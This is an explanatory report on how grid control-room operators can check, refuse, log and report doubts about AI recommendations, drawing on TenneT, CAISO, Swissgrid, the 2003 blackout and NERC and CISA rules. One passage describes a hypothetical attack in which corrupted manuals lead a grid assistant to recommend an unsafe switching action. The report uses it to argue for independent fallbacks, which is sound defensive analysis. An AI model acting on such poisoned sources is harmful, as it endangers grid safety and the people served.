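# How Control-Room Staff Can Report Doubts About AI Recommendations in Critical Infrastructure

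## AI recommendations in the control room and the doubts they raise

A control room is a workplace where a small team monitors and controls an electricity grid, a railway, a waterworks or another system whose equipment may be hundreds of kilometres away. The people on shift, called operators, read measurements and alarms on screens and send commands by computer or telephone. Software has helped them with calculations for decades, and increasingly it also proposes what to do. Some of the newer proposals come from artificial intelligence (AI), which here can mean a program that learned patterns from past data, a large language model that reads and writes text, or a search method that examines far more options than a person could. A recommendation is an action, forecast or diagnosis that AI proposes and a person may accept or reject. Now and then an operator has a doubt, which is a judgement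 that a recommendation is or may be wrong. The operator has to respond to the doubt, but often cannot prove it before the decision is due.

The argument for using AI in control rooms is mainly about speed. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project on AI for critical infrastructure, argues that conventional tools give robust answers but can be too slow for some real-time decisions. It adds that humans remain accountable for the consequences. Electricity grids offer some of the best-documented examples of both the need for speed and human accountability.

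### A shift in a grid control room

A grid's wires store no electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. In Europe, the grid's frequency is 50 hertz when the two are balanced. It falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, divide the job into estimating how much power customers will draw, scheduling power stations to meet that demand, and deciding which lines will carry the power. Some of this happens the day before and some during the day. The rest of the job is handling emergencies, where Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, sees the greatest need for help because alarms can arrive at a rate of 1,000 an hour.

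Operators spend a growing part of their shift on congestion, which occurs when the lines cannot carry all the power on offer. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed this at TenneT, the company that runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and in large parts of Germany. Operators there intervene more often than they used to, with thinner safety margins, and piece their information together from many separate systems. They can pay one power station to produce less and another to produce more, or order a wind farm to cut its output. They can also change how the lines connect inside a substation to send the power along a different path. This switching costs almost nothing, but the number of options makes it difficult. Nine substations with five settings each would give almost two million combinations.

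The operator's main instrument is the energy management system, the software that gathers grid measurements, estimates the grid's condition and tests it against possible failures. The estimating falls to a program called the state estimator. Meters fail, drift and report at slightly different moments, and some points on the grid have no meter at all, so the program computes the most likely condition of the whole grid from what it has. In the standard method it searches for the set of voltages *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

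J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the reading of one meter, hᵢ(x) is the reading expected from physics if *x* were the true state, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error, which is used to give accurate meters more weight. Suppose one meter shows 100 megawatts entering a line and another shows 60 leaving it. Line losses can't plausibly explain the gap, and readings from neighbouring equipment will usually show which meter is wrong.

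Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. It removes one element at a time, such as a line or a generator, and recalculates the flows. Engineers call a grid "N-1 secure" if it can withstand the loss of any one element. If two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and each is carrying 60, nothing on the screen looks wrong, but if either fails, the other has to carry 120. The operator should therefore act while both still work. Control-room teams run such studies round the clock. According to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026), TenneT's new in-house program runs them at least ten times as fast as before.

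All of this is conventional software, and an operator who questions a result can usually trace it to a meter, a breaker or a line rating in the grid model. This is often harder with AI tools.

### Tools that inform, tools that recommend and tools that act

Some AI tools only provide information, such as a forecast, and the operator decides what, if anything, to do about it. Others recommend a particular action and wait for the operator to respond. A few take action themselves, and the operator sees the result afterwards.

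Forecasting is the most established use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load, already uses two machine-learning forecasts, described in its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both run every hour and look two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast is an average of seven models.

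The outage assistant at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) falls between informing and recommending. CAISO is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, which gives it authority over the grid companies there. Those companies need its review before they take equipment out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that CAISO receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, which take about 40 hours of staff time to review. In mid-2025 the assistant, called Genie, was still a pilot. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes staff testing its components one by one. One scanned free-text notes for operational keywords, and another compared each request with past outages at similar equipment. Genie was in production by the 2026 meeting of the IEEE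 Power & Energy Society. Each night it now analyses the next day's 500-plus requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies, and human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the firm that supplies Genie, and the figures measure its speed, not how often it misses a bad request.

TenneT's GridOptions tool clearly makes recommendations: it gives operators a set of plans to choose from. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how the first version worked on a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. In the evening, the tool takes the next day's forecasts and runs a fast, simplified calculation of the power flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations, both with the grid intact and with single failures. It keeps the arrangements that stay safe for long periods and combines them into plans for the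 whole day, using many different weightings of line loading against switching effort. It then selects 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another, and the simulator that TenneT uses in ordinary operations checks each one in full. The whole run takes about an hour. The operator then chooses a plan, possibly using information the program did not have.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, confirm that GridOptions is in use in the control room and covers the next 24 hours. They also note that the tool presents evidence for and against each option, but the operator cannot tell it that an option is bad, or why. NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, found switching tools of this type partly developed and operational at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but still judged the technology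 to be at an early stage.

The tools built on large language models have attracted more attention, but apart from Genie, most remain in laboratories or demonstrations. The best known is eGridGPT, a research prototype from the US laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. In its design, a language model suggests actions, a simulated copy of the grid tests them, and a human decides, because, as Choi, Jain and colleagues put it, eGridGPT is neither legally accountable nor able to carry out its own suggestions. In 2024 they tested it on a much simpler task, matching the names of equipment between two grid models. Kroposki's slides include a mock-up in which an alarm assistant proposes an action, such as adjusting generation as the frequency falls, and the operator answers yes or no. In June 2026, *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presented a government-funded alarm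 dashboard that runs on local computers. It also listed obstacles to adoption, including extreme events that no model has trained on and confidentiality agreements that keep real grid data out of training.

Other organisations are at a similar stage. EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, has a public demonstration of an alarm assistant that gained "basic suggested actions" this year. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) shows the German institute Fraunhofer running its GridCompanion in a laboratory control room. PNNL (2026), another US national laboratory, announced in July that it would work with Amazon to evaluate AI tools for grid operators.

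Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss high-voltage grid, has gone furthest in automating decisions. Its Optimizer buys control energy, the short-notice power that restores the balance between supply and demand. It chooses and activates the cheapest offers by itself, and operators regularly check the results. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, dates this change to between January and May 2025. Before that, the Optimizer was a decision-support tool, and operators judged its proposals. Doubts now tend to concern actions it has already taken, so the useful question is whether to let it repeat them.

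### What an operator may doubt

The simplest doubt is about the input data. If a field crew has opened a breaker but the signal still shows it closed, the tool may calculate correctly and still recommend sending more power down a line that is out of service. ERCOT's experience with conventional market software suggests that such faults can last. Most of the odd prices in its real-time market came from erroneous input data, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months, even though people study prices closely because money depends on them.

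A tool can also give a wrong answer from good data. For example, an outage assistant might compare a request with a past outage at a substation with nearly the same name, and mark as routine a job that would leave a town on a single line. Genie's components are tested separately because of the risk that a language model will hallucinate, or confidently invent false statements, according to an OATI vice-president quoted in Latitude Media. Optimisers go wrong differently. GridOptions, for example, screens its options with a simplified calculation, so the full simulator has to check those that pass. An operator who knows about that second check has good reason to worry less about the arithmetic and more about what is missing from the forecast.

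Operators may also doubt a recommendation because nobody can explain it. Suppose that at four in the afternoon the battery forecast for the evening drops by a third. The forecast is an average of seven models, and no one on shift can tell which of them changed or why. It may be right, but the operator has no grounds for trusting or rejecting it. ERCOT observes that experienced engineers hesitate over recommendations whose reasoning they cannot follow, especially when reliability is at stake. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) says few utilities would be able to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what actions it had taken and why. If that is right, such a doubt may stay unresolved even once there is time to investigate it.

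A gradual decline in a model's accuracy is harder to notice than any single error. For example, after solar panels and a data centre are added to a district, the typical error of a model trained on the district's past demand might rise from 2 to 4 per cent over two months. No single evening's error looks alarming, and each shift sees only the errors on its own evenings. ERCOT warns that machine-learning models need continuous tuning because the grid keeps changing, sometimes very fast. Operators may well compensate by routinely adding a little reserve each night, which hides the decline from the people who maintain the model.

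The last kind of doubt is about the people around the tool. When Swissgrid's Optimizer first arrived, operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took up too much of their time. The company brought in interns to increase its use, and the project's stated goal became to make the rate of use as high as possible. Steiner presents this as a success, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone punished an operator for declining a recommendation. But under such a target, every refusal is a shortfall, even a correct one. If a supervisor in another control room read out each operator's acceptance rate every month, an operator there might doubt whether anyone wants to hear objections. This problem is separate from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong.

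### How long a doubt can wait

What happens after an operator doubts a recommendation depends more on the time available than on the kind of doubt. Koster and colleagues sat with operators at TenneT in two sessions and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Forecasts became more certain as a decision got closer to real time, but operators had less time to consider it. They therefore tend to get the best evidence against a recommendation when they have the least time to use it.

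An operator who doubts a recommended switching action during a disturbance has minutes to raise the doubt. For an unplanned line outage, Koster and colleagues sketch a future version of the tool in which the operator limits the calculation to under five minutes and then picks a plan. Nobody outside the room can give useful advice that quickly. If the same recommendation comes the evening before, the operator has hours, which is enough time to run another study or wake a specialist.

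Staff have weeks to report a forecast that runs too low every windy Sunday. The operator can correct for the error each time, but only someone who sees many shifts together can establish the pattern, and only the people who maintain the model can fix it. Doubts about how management uses a tool have no such deadline, but it can be hard to find the right person to report them to. If the managers who set a target for accepting the tool's recommendations also receive the complaints about that target, the operator may need to report to someone outside the company.

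An operator who doubts an AI recommendation can refuse it, if they have the authority, and can record the disagreement. Beyond the shift, the operator can report the doubt inside the infrastructure company, which may pass it to the tool's supplier. The operator can also report it in confidence to an outside body, or to a regulator under whatever protection the law gives. One doubt may need several of these routes, because refusing a bad switching plan protects the grid that night but leaves the fault in the tool for the next shift.

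## Refusing a recommendation during a shift

Overriding software means rejecting, changing or reversing what it recommends or does. With TenneT's GridOptions, that can mean choosing another plan from the list, or none. With Swissgrid's Optimizer, the operator has to correct something that has already happened. In both cases the original problem remains, such as a line that is about to overload, so the operator also has to decide what to do instead, even if that is to wait.

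Rules on grid limits largely determine how much time an operator has. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules in North America. Some limits protect against cascading outages, in which one failure overloads other equipment until that disconnects too. If the grid crosses one of these limits, operators usually have 15 minutes to bring it back. Companies must also assess the condition of their grid at least every 30 minutes. Most do so every five, which leaves time to repair a calculation that fails. The paper covers conventional software, but the deadlines are the same whatever software the operator uses. It reports that control rooms had few if any AI tools for contingency analysis in 2024, because the layout of the grid changes too often for training data to stay valid.

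### Checks that fit into the time

The quickest check is on the input data. Operators constantly test their displays against simple physics, such as whether a line showing no flow has an open breaker, or whether the power entering a substation matches the power leaving it. If a recommendation relies on a line showing no flow, a call to a field crew may establish whether the reading is correct. A refusal is also easiest to explain to someone else when the reason is bad input.

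A rough calculation can catch large errors. Anderson and colleagues describe two parallel lines, each near 70 per cent of its limit. An operator can estimate in their head that losing either would overload the other by 40 per cent. The contingency analysis gives 34.8 per cent. If an AI tool described the lines as secure, the operator could reject its advice without knowing how the tool worked. This method has limits, though. Experienced operators can usually tell whether an action will raise or lower a voltage, but in unusual conditions they find it very difficult to judge by how much.

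For a closer check, the operator can save a snapshot of the grid, load it into a separate study program and try the recommended action there. This helps only if the study program doesn't share the AI tool's mistake. Whitely, Isenmonger and Eto (2013), in *Perspectives on Real-Time Grid Operating Technologies to Manage Reliability*, interviewed staff at 11 grid organisations in western North America about their conventional tools. The state estimator and contingency analysis at these organisations relied on the same network model. Many switches had no meter, and the model treated them as closed unless someone entered their true position. An AI tool and a study program that both used such a model would both treat an open switch as able to carry power.

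Contingency analysis also has weaknesses. It compares the grid before and after a failure and assumes that the grid gets safely from one condition to the other. It generally doesn't account for other equipment that the failure would disconnect. Its agreement with an AI recommendation is therefore useful evidence but not proof. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and the operator still has to find out which.

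Deciding whether to refuse a recommendation may take a second person. When a contingency calculation fails to reach a solution, operators usually call the operations engineer at once. The engineer works out whether the model contains an error or the grid really would collapse. An engineer could help with an AI recommendation in much the same way. They might know, for example, that a new transformer went into service yesterday and is not yet in the model. At night there may be nobody to call. Many of the people Whitely and colleagues interviewed wanted an engineer on duty around the clock, and many of the larger organisations were still trying to create such posts.

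A call to the neighbouring grid company is often the most independent check, because the neighbour has its own meters and model and can read the flow at the far end of a shared line. The reliability coordinator monitors a wider area and may notice that a switching plan would solve one company's overload by moving it to another.

If the doubt remains, the operator can fall back on a method that doesn't use the AI. For the most dangerous known problems, engineers study the grid in advance and write procedures that operators can carry out quickly. Operators can also go back to direct measurements. Whitely and colleagues found that operators did this when they knew the contingency tool had left out an automatic protection scheme.

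The fallback has to be separate from the tool. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hypothetical attack on a grid assistant that reads manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network. The attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. An operator who is short of time accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. Looking up the procedure in the corrupted source would only confirm the mistake. A copy of the procedure that the assistant and its suppliers cannot change would be a better check.

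Finally, operators can act on their own judgement. They normally try free measures first, such as switching a line or connecting a capacitor to raise the local voltage. Next they pay power stations to change their output. In an emergency they can shed load, cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. An operator who doubts the AI's plan but can't prove it wrong could follow the same order, starting with a step that is easy to reverse and keeping the plan as a fallback.

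### The authority to refuse

North American grid rules impose both a duty to act and a duty to obey. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these rules as mandatory reliability standards for high-voltage grids. Its standard TOP-001 covers real-time operation. In that standard, a "Transmission Operator" is a company that runs high-voltage lines, not an individual employee.

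Under the version of AESO's *Transmission Operations* that takes effect in Alberta, Canada, in January 2028, a company that runs high-voltage lines must act to keep its area reliable, either by its own actions or by giving operating instructions to others. The text does not make this duty depend on what software recommends, so the company still has to act if a line overloads and the tool proposes nothing.

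A company that receives an operating instruction must comply unless it physically cannot, for example because a switch has jammed, or unless complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Putting power on a line while a crew is working on it would probably violate a safety requirement, and pushing a transformer beyond its rating could violate an equipment requirement. A company that declines must tell whoever gave the instruction that it cannot comply. If it declines because of a requirement, it must be able to produce a copy of that requirement later.

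NERC's *TOP-001-6* contains the same exceptions to the duty to help another grid company that asks. Under *IRO-001-4*, a companion standard on reliability coordinators, refusing on any other ground is a severe violation, and so is failing to report an inability to comply.

These rules govern instructions between people and organisations. NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, and excludes a discussion of possible options. A plan that an AI tool displays is therefore not an operating instruction, so under TOP-001 the operator can reject it without showing that it is impossible or unlawful. Company policy may be stricter, and EU law requires human oversight of some AI systems.

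An AI recommendation becomes an operating instruction like any other once a person issues it as one. Suppose a program at the reliability coordinator recommends opening a line, and the person on shift there accepts the recommendation and phones the grid company with an instruction to open it. The grid company's operator suspects that the program used an old network model, but the fact that the software has probably made a mistake is not among the grounds for refusing the instruction. AESO's text also does not require the caller to mention that the recommendation came from software.

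The operator can still question the instruction before carrying it out. If opening the line would overload a transformer, the operator can say so and refuse on equipment grounds. If the plan is merely worse than another one, the operator can argue against it but has no clear right to refuse. The person who first decides whether to turn a recommendation into an instruction is therefore best placed to catch a doubtful one, because those who receive the instruction have less freedom to refuse it and probably know less about the tool.

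Offshore oil and gas workers have a broader right of refusal, known as stop-work authority. A 2013 US regulation requires companies to let everyone on an offshore facility stop work or decline a task, without fear of reprisal, when they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. They don't have to name a rule that the work would break. Anyone who receives the order to stop must obey at once, and work resumes only when the person with final authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed.

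A grid company could not simply copy this. A crew can usually make a drilling job safe and then pause it, but nobody can pause a grid while they investigate. If a line is overloading, leaving everything as it is may be the most dangerous choice. It would make more sense to let any operator suspend the AI tool while the grid keeps running under the older procedures. TOP-001 goes a small way towards this. Its Alberta version requires companies to give operating staff the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. That lets operators stop someone else from switching off a tool at a bad moment, but it does not clearly let them switch off a tool they distrust.

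### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The best-documented case of control-room staff facing contradictory evidence is the North American blackout of August 2003. The failure began in conventional alarm software at FirstEnergy, a grid company in Ohio, and no AI was involved. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon from telephone recordings, logs and interviews. All times are local.

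The last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's control room at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled, and it had no function to warn anyone that it had stopped. Most of the energy management system kept collecting correct data, so an operator who opened the right display could still have seen that a line had disconnected. But the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well, so they did not know they needed to look.

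Three of the company's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Meanwhile, the control room kept receiving calls. Several came from American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring grid company, and others came from the two companies' reliability coordinators, MISO for FirstEnergy and PJM for AEP.

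| Time | Caller | What the caller reported | What FirstEnergy's operators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | A shared line, Star–South Canton, had disconnected and reconnected at 14:27 | Replied that they had seen nothing; discussed it at 14:51 but did not pursue it |
| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at the site confirmed the event | Replied that they had no alarms and saw no problem |
| From 15:35 | Power stations, including the Perry nuclear plant | Voltage spikes and other disturbances | Began to suspect a fault, but on someone else's system |
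| 15:36 | MISO | A line would overload if a second line failed; the second line had in fact failed at 15:32 | By FirstEnergy's later account, looked into it and found the 15:05 outage; investigators found no record of this |
| 15:45 | AEP | More lines were overloading | Recognised that Star–South Canton was out of service |
| 15:56 | PJM | Another major line, Sammis–Star, appeared to be over its emergency limit | Could not confirm it, and thought AEP had lost equipment |

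The operators relied on their screens to judge the calls, when they should have treated the calls as a reason to check the screens. They could also have used contingency analysis, which FirstEnergy's staff ran by hand because the automatic version had given trouble since 1995. The company expected them to run it whenever they had questions about the state of the grid, but nobody consulted it that afternoon. When an operator finally compared AEP's report with the actual position of the breakers, the report proved correct.

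FirstEnergy's computers automatically paged its IT support engineers when remote consoles failed at about 14:20, when the main alarm server failed at 14:41 and when its backup failed at 14:54. The engineers restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again, and the task force found no sign that they had told the control room about the server failures.

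FirstEnergy said that its IT staff did not know the alarms had stopped until 15:42, when an operator told them, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." A later passage of the task force's report says instead that the IT staff told the operators. One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written that entry afterwards. In both accounts, almost an hour and a half passed before the two groups shared what they knew.

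The operators did not share much with one another either. They sat in rooms on opposite sides of a hall, and each kept a handwritten log. Any one call could have been a fault at the caller's end, and at 15:20 AEP decided to treat some of its own readings as a "fluke". Someone who knew that several calls were about the same part of Ohio would have found them much harder to dismiss.

At 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that it looked as if they were losing the system. The task force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line disconnected at 16:05:57 could have averted the wider blackout. Nobody at FirstEnergy tried this, and the company had no automatic scheme for it, could switch off few customers remotely, and had given its operators no simulator training for emergencies. After the line disconnected, the failures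 spread too fast for anyone to stop them, across an area with an estimated 50 million people.

The case offers no direct evidence of how often operators reject good or bad AI advice, but it shows how a failed tool can affect the way people treat evidence against it. An AI assistant summarising the alarms that afternoon would have had no new alarms to summarise, and might have produced a fluent report that the grid was quiet. A company could guard against this by displaying the time of the last valid input next to every recommendation, and by having support staff tell the control room as soon as they start repairing a tool. After the blackout, the task force recommended something similar to the second measure, which was that FirstEnergy's IT staff should not change how the monitoring tools performed without the operating staff's knowledge and consent.

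### Protection for operators who shed load

Cutting off 1,500 megawatts would have blacked out much of two cities to prevent something most people would then never have known about. The task force saw that the threat of lawsuits or punishment might make operators hesitate. Its eighth recommendation was that legislators and regulators protect companies and individual operators from liability suits for shedding load under approved guidelines, and publicly affirm that such action was not a sign of operator failure.

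The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) describes no new law on liability. Some US state regulators had said informally that existing protection was adequate. The federal energy regulator would consider limits on liability case by case, when companies asked to include them in their terms of service. Canadian authorities considered their existing laws and tariffs sufficient. NERC had adopted standards on when to shed load by hand, and the task force presumed that operators who followed them would have adequate protection against liability claims.

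The task force concluded that the recommendation needed no further action, but said that protection meant to cover all operators should be in a NERC standard. It also called for constant vigilance, because fear of retaliation could stop operators from shedding load in time.

This protection is narrow for an operator who doubts an AI recommendation. It would help an operator who sheds load because the approved guidelines require it, even though the AI advised waiting. It was not written for an operator who rejects a switching plan, or who sheds load on a hunch that the guidelines don't support. A company that wants operators to use their judgement in those cases would have to offer its own protection, for instance by promising not to punish a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong.

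### When refusal fails or does harm

Sometimes there is too little time to check anything. At 15:35 on the day of the blackout, AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350-megawatt reduction in the power flowing across an overloaded line. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 megawatts, so staff sensibly tried to confirm why AEP needed so much. They were still discussing it when the line disconnected at 15:41. The reduction would hardly have helped, because most of the power on the line was serving local customers. But if it had been the right remedy, the six-minute delay could have been disastrous.

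AI might shorten these intervals if companies use it to run the grid closer to its limits, or lengthen them by giving earlier warnings. The tool's calculation also takes time, so if it takes ten minutes of a 15-minute emergency, the operator has five minutes left to disagree.

Some recommendations cannot be checked independently when they are made. For example, an operator at noon cannot measure that evening's wind. The operator can compare two forecasts, but both may use the same weather data. A company can at least preserve whatever independence the older forecast provides by running it alongside a new AI tool. If the company retires the older forecast to save money, the operator may have only experience and phone calls to rely on.

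Operators' experience may also fade. For *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in Nordic grid, hydropower and nuclear control rooms and collected questionnaires from 15 grid operators. Many interviewees worried that more automation would turn operators into passive observers. One, from a grid company, feared having to step in after a failure without support from the tools and without being comfortable in the role. Operators in these control rooms still learn much of their job by making decisions on shift, so automating those decisions would also remove the practice. These expectations come from people who know the work well, but they concern automation in general and are not measurements of lost skill.

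Whitely and colleagues spoke to one small grid company whose staff saw little use for the advanced tools because they knew the grid's few possible configurations well. On a large grid, nobody can remember every configuration, so operators need a fallback more and are less able to improvise one. Regular practice with the AI switched off would help, especially if the exercises included faults that the tool had missed. Otherwise, operators may have the right to refuse a recommendation, but nobody on shift may feel able to run the grid without the tool.

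Operators can also be wrong to refuse. FirstEnergy's operators rejected correct information for more than an hour because it conflicted with what they saw. Even an experienced operator could make the same mistake by trusting a familiar display over a new AI tool.

How sure should an operator be before refusing? A simple calculation helps. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *A* the expected harm of accepting it if it is wrong, and *R* the expected harm of refusing it if it is right. Refusal does less harm on average when:

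p × A > (1 − p) × R, which is the same as p > R / (A + R)

Suppose the tool recommends paying a power station €20,000 to reduce its output, so that the loss of one line cannot overload another. Accepting the recommendation wastes €20,000 if the tool is wrong, while refusing it may leave a town without power if the tool is right. If the harm from refusing a correct recommendation averages €180,000, after allowing for the chance that the line never fails, the operator should refuse only if the tool is more than 90 per cent likely to be wrong. Now suppose the tool recommends cancelling the same precaution to save the €20,000. Wrongly accepting now causes the €180,000 harm and wrongly refusing wastes €20,000, so the operator should refuse if the tool is more than 10 per cent likely to be wrong.

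The figures are invented, and no operator will work through the formula during an emergency. But operators can still apply the principle that refusing a recommendation should take much less doubt when it removes a safety margin than when it adds to one. Sometimes a third option is better than either accepting or refusing, such as accepting half of the proposed reduction while an engineer checks the rest.

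AESO's TOP-001 is similarly cautious and requires companies with different figures for the same operating limit to use the most restrictive one. In 2003, FirstEnergy believed that the Sammis–Star line could carry 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical load, in an emergency, while MISO, PJM and AEP were using 1,076. When PJM called at 15:56 to warn that the line was over its limit, a rule to use the lower figure would have given FirstEnergy's operators a reason to act before they had settled who was right. They had ten minutes left, and NERC later required FirstEnergy to be able to cut 1,500 megawatts on command within that time.

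## Recording the disagreement

An operator who refuses a recommendation usually deals with the immediate problem and moves on. Unless someone records what happened, the people who maintain the tool will see at most that one suggestion went unused, and the next shift may get the same bad advice. A good record lets someone who was not in the room work out later whether the tool or the operator was right.

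### What a usable record holds

The table below gives a record for an invented case in which a switching tool recommends moving power onto line 12. A field crew has opened a breaker on that line, but the signal still shows it closed.

| Item | Invented entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Recommended 02:14, refused 02:17, entry written 02:40 | Match the decision with alarms, measurements and phone calls |
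| Software version | Switching tool 3.2, grid model of 4 May | Tell whether an update has already fixed the fault |
| Inputs | Saved snapshot of the grid, wind forecast of 01:45 | Run the calculation again |
| Output | Move 80 megawatts onto line 12; two lower-ranked options | See what the operator saw |
| Stated confidence | 91 per cent | Check whether high confidence goes with being right |
| Operator's action | Refused; cut a power station's output by 80 megawatts | Compare the two remedies |
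| Reason code | Wrong input data | Find similar cases |
| Free text | "Crew says north breaker is open. Screen shows closed." | Find the particular fault |
| Later outcome | Signal repaired 09:40; rerun with the breaker open shows line 14 overloaded | Judge the refusal |

Without the reason code and the free text, a reviewer would know only that the operator preferred to pay a power station. The tool may have been wrong, there may have been no crew free to do the switching, or the operator may have misread the screen. The reviewer could ask, but after another 20 shifts the operator may not remember.

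Inputs missing from the record do more damage, because their absence can make a real fault look like an operator's mistake. After the signal is repaired at 09:40, a reviewer who runs the tool at noon on current data gets a sensible answer, and the operator's refusal looks unnecessary. Only the saved snapshot shows that the tool's input at 02:14 had the breaker as closed.

The behaviour of AI tools is harder to reproduce than that of conventional software, which normally gives the same output for the same version and inputs. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) attributes this to models that are not deterministic and to changing data, configurations and policies. A company that uses a language model should therefore keep the exact text the operator read, along with any manuals or tickets the model drew on. For a forecast like ERCOT's, a company should keep the result of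 each of the seven models, not just their average.

The confidence figure becomes useful only across many records. If 500 recommendations each carry a figure of 90 per cent and 450 prove sound, the figure is accurate. If only 300 do, it has been misleading the operators who rely on it.

A short list of reason codes might include wrong input data, a conflict with a limit or procedure, no time to carry out the action, a better option, and a recommendation that the operator could not explain. Lack of time isn't a doubt about the tool's correctness, and reviewers who count it as one will blame the model for problems such as a shortage of field crews. Most entries end up under "other" if there are too few codes, while a tired operator given 40 will pick the first one that roughly fits.

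Few companies may be able to produce such a record today. The expert who told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's actions was giving a personal judgement, not a survey result. But Wilden also reports that unauditable outputs are keeping utilities from using AI more widely. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that regulators have warned that the increasing use of AI to manage public utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

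### A contract between person and machine

A 2024 white paper by NERC describes the relationship between an operator and an AI tool as a "contract" that covers how people should report wrong predictions and how the machine should respond. This makes reporting errors part of the normal use of the tool, so a company that buys a tool with no way to receive these reports still needs to add one.

TenneT's GridOptions has no channel for operators to report doubts about its recommendations. Koster and colleagues propose a version in which the operator can fix the arrangement of one substation and ask for a new calculation around it. The operator would get a better plan, and the request would leave a precise record of the objection. An engineer can learn more from "Keep substation 4 as it is" than from a click on "reject", and the operator has no extra typing to do. However, repeated calculations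 would produce a large number of results, and Koster and colleagues list managing them as a separate design problem.

Deciding how the tool should respond is harder. At a minimum, it could confirm that it has stored the report and warn the next operator that a colleague has disputed the same recommendation. It could also stop repeating the recommendation until the input in question has changed. Changing the model itself is riskier, because the operator may be wrong, and a model that learned from every refusal would learn those mistakes too.

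### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives voluntary advice on AI in industrial control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it in collaboration with the other seven. It covers electricity, water, transport and other sectors, and deals mainly with machine learning, language models and AI agents.

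The agencies' advice on logging matches much of the table above. They recommend that companies log the inputs and outputs of AI components. In an example about predicting when equipment needs maintenance, the log holds all the system's operating data, including timestamps. The agencies also want the AI to have its own identity in the log, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. This matters most for tools that act by themselves, such as Swissgrid's Optimizer. If the log attributes every purchase to the operator on duty, nobody can later tell the tool's decisions from the operator's corrections.

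However, the guidance contains no field for an operator's reason, so a company could follow all of the logging advice and know exactly what its AI recommended but not why an operator rejected a recommendation.

CISA and its partners also recommend performance indicators that track how well the AI works over time. Companies should know under which conditions the system fails and what share of its alarms are false. They should also set thresholds for returning to a method without AI, and records of justified refusals could help set them. If an AI forecast goes wrong mainly on windy Sundays, for instance, the company could use the older forecast only on those days.

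The guidance comes closest to giving staff a voice when it recommends regular review sessions with vendors, governance boards and operators to discuss results and address concerns. Most of the document uses "operators" in the phrase "owners and operators" to mean companies, but some passages clearly use it to mean people at the controls. Since companies call these meetings, the operators they invite are probably staff. But the guidance gives individual staff no right to put an item on the agenda, no way to raise a doubt between meetings and no named person to receive it, so whether a night-shift operator's doubt reaches the meeting depends on the company.

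### Logged adjustments in California

CAISO, which runs the grid in most of California, has recorded for years how people correct software. The software is conventional, and the corrections mostly concern how much power to have ready rather than which lines to switch. After the day-ahead market, a further calculation checks that enough power stations will be available the next day to meet a target, which by default is only the forecast demand. *Department of Market Monitoring Update* (Hildebrandt, 2024) explains that operators raise this target because solar and wind farms may produce less than forecast and customers may use more.

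The adjustments can be large. Operators added 4,602 megawatts, or almost 11 per cent, to a forecast of 42,893 for the hour ending at 18:00 on 8 September 2024. CAISO's *Day Ahead Summer Report* (2024) also shows that the available supply in that hour fell 388 megawatts short of the raised target but would have met the original one. On a day with much lower demand, CAISO's *Day-Ahead System Summary* lists 3,149 megawatts added to a forecast of 25,271 for the hour ending at 19:00, and none added for the hour before. Anyone can see from these tables when operators departed from the forecast and by how much.

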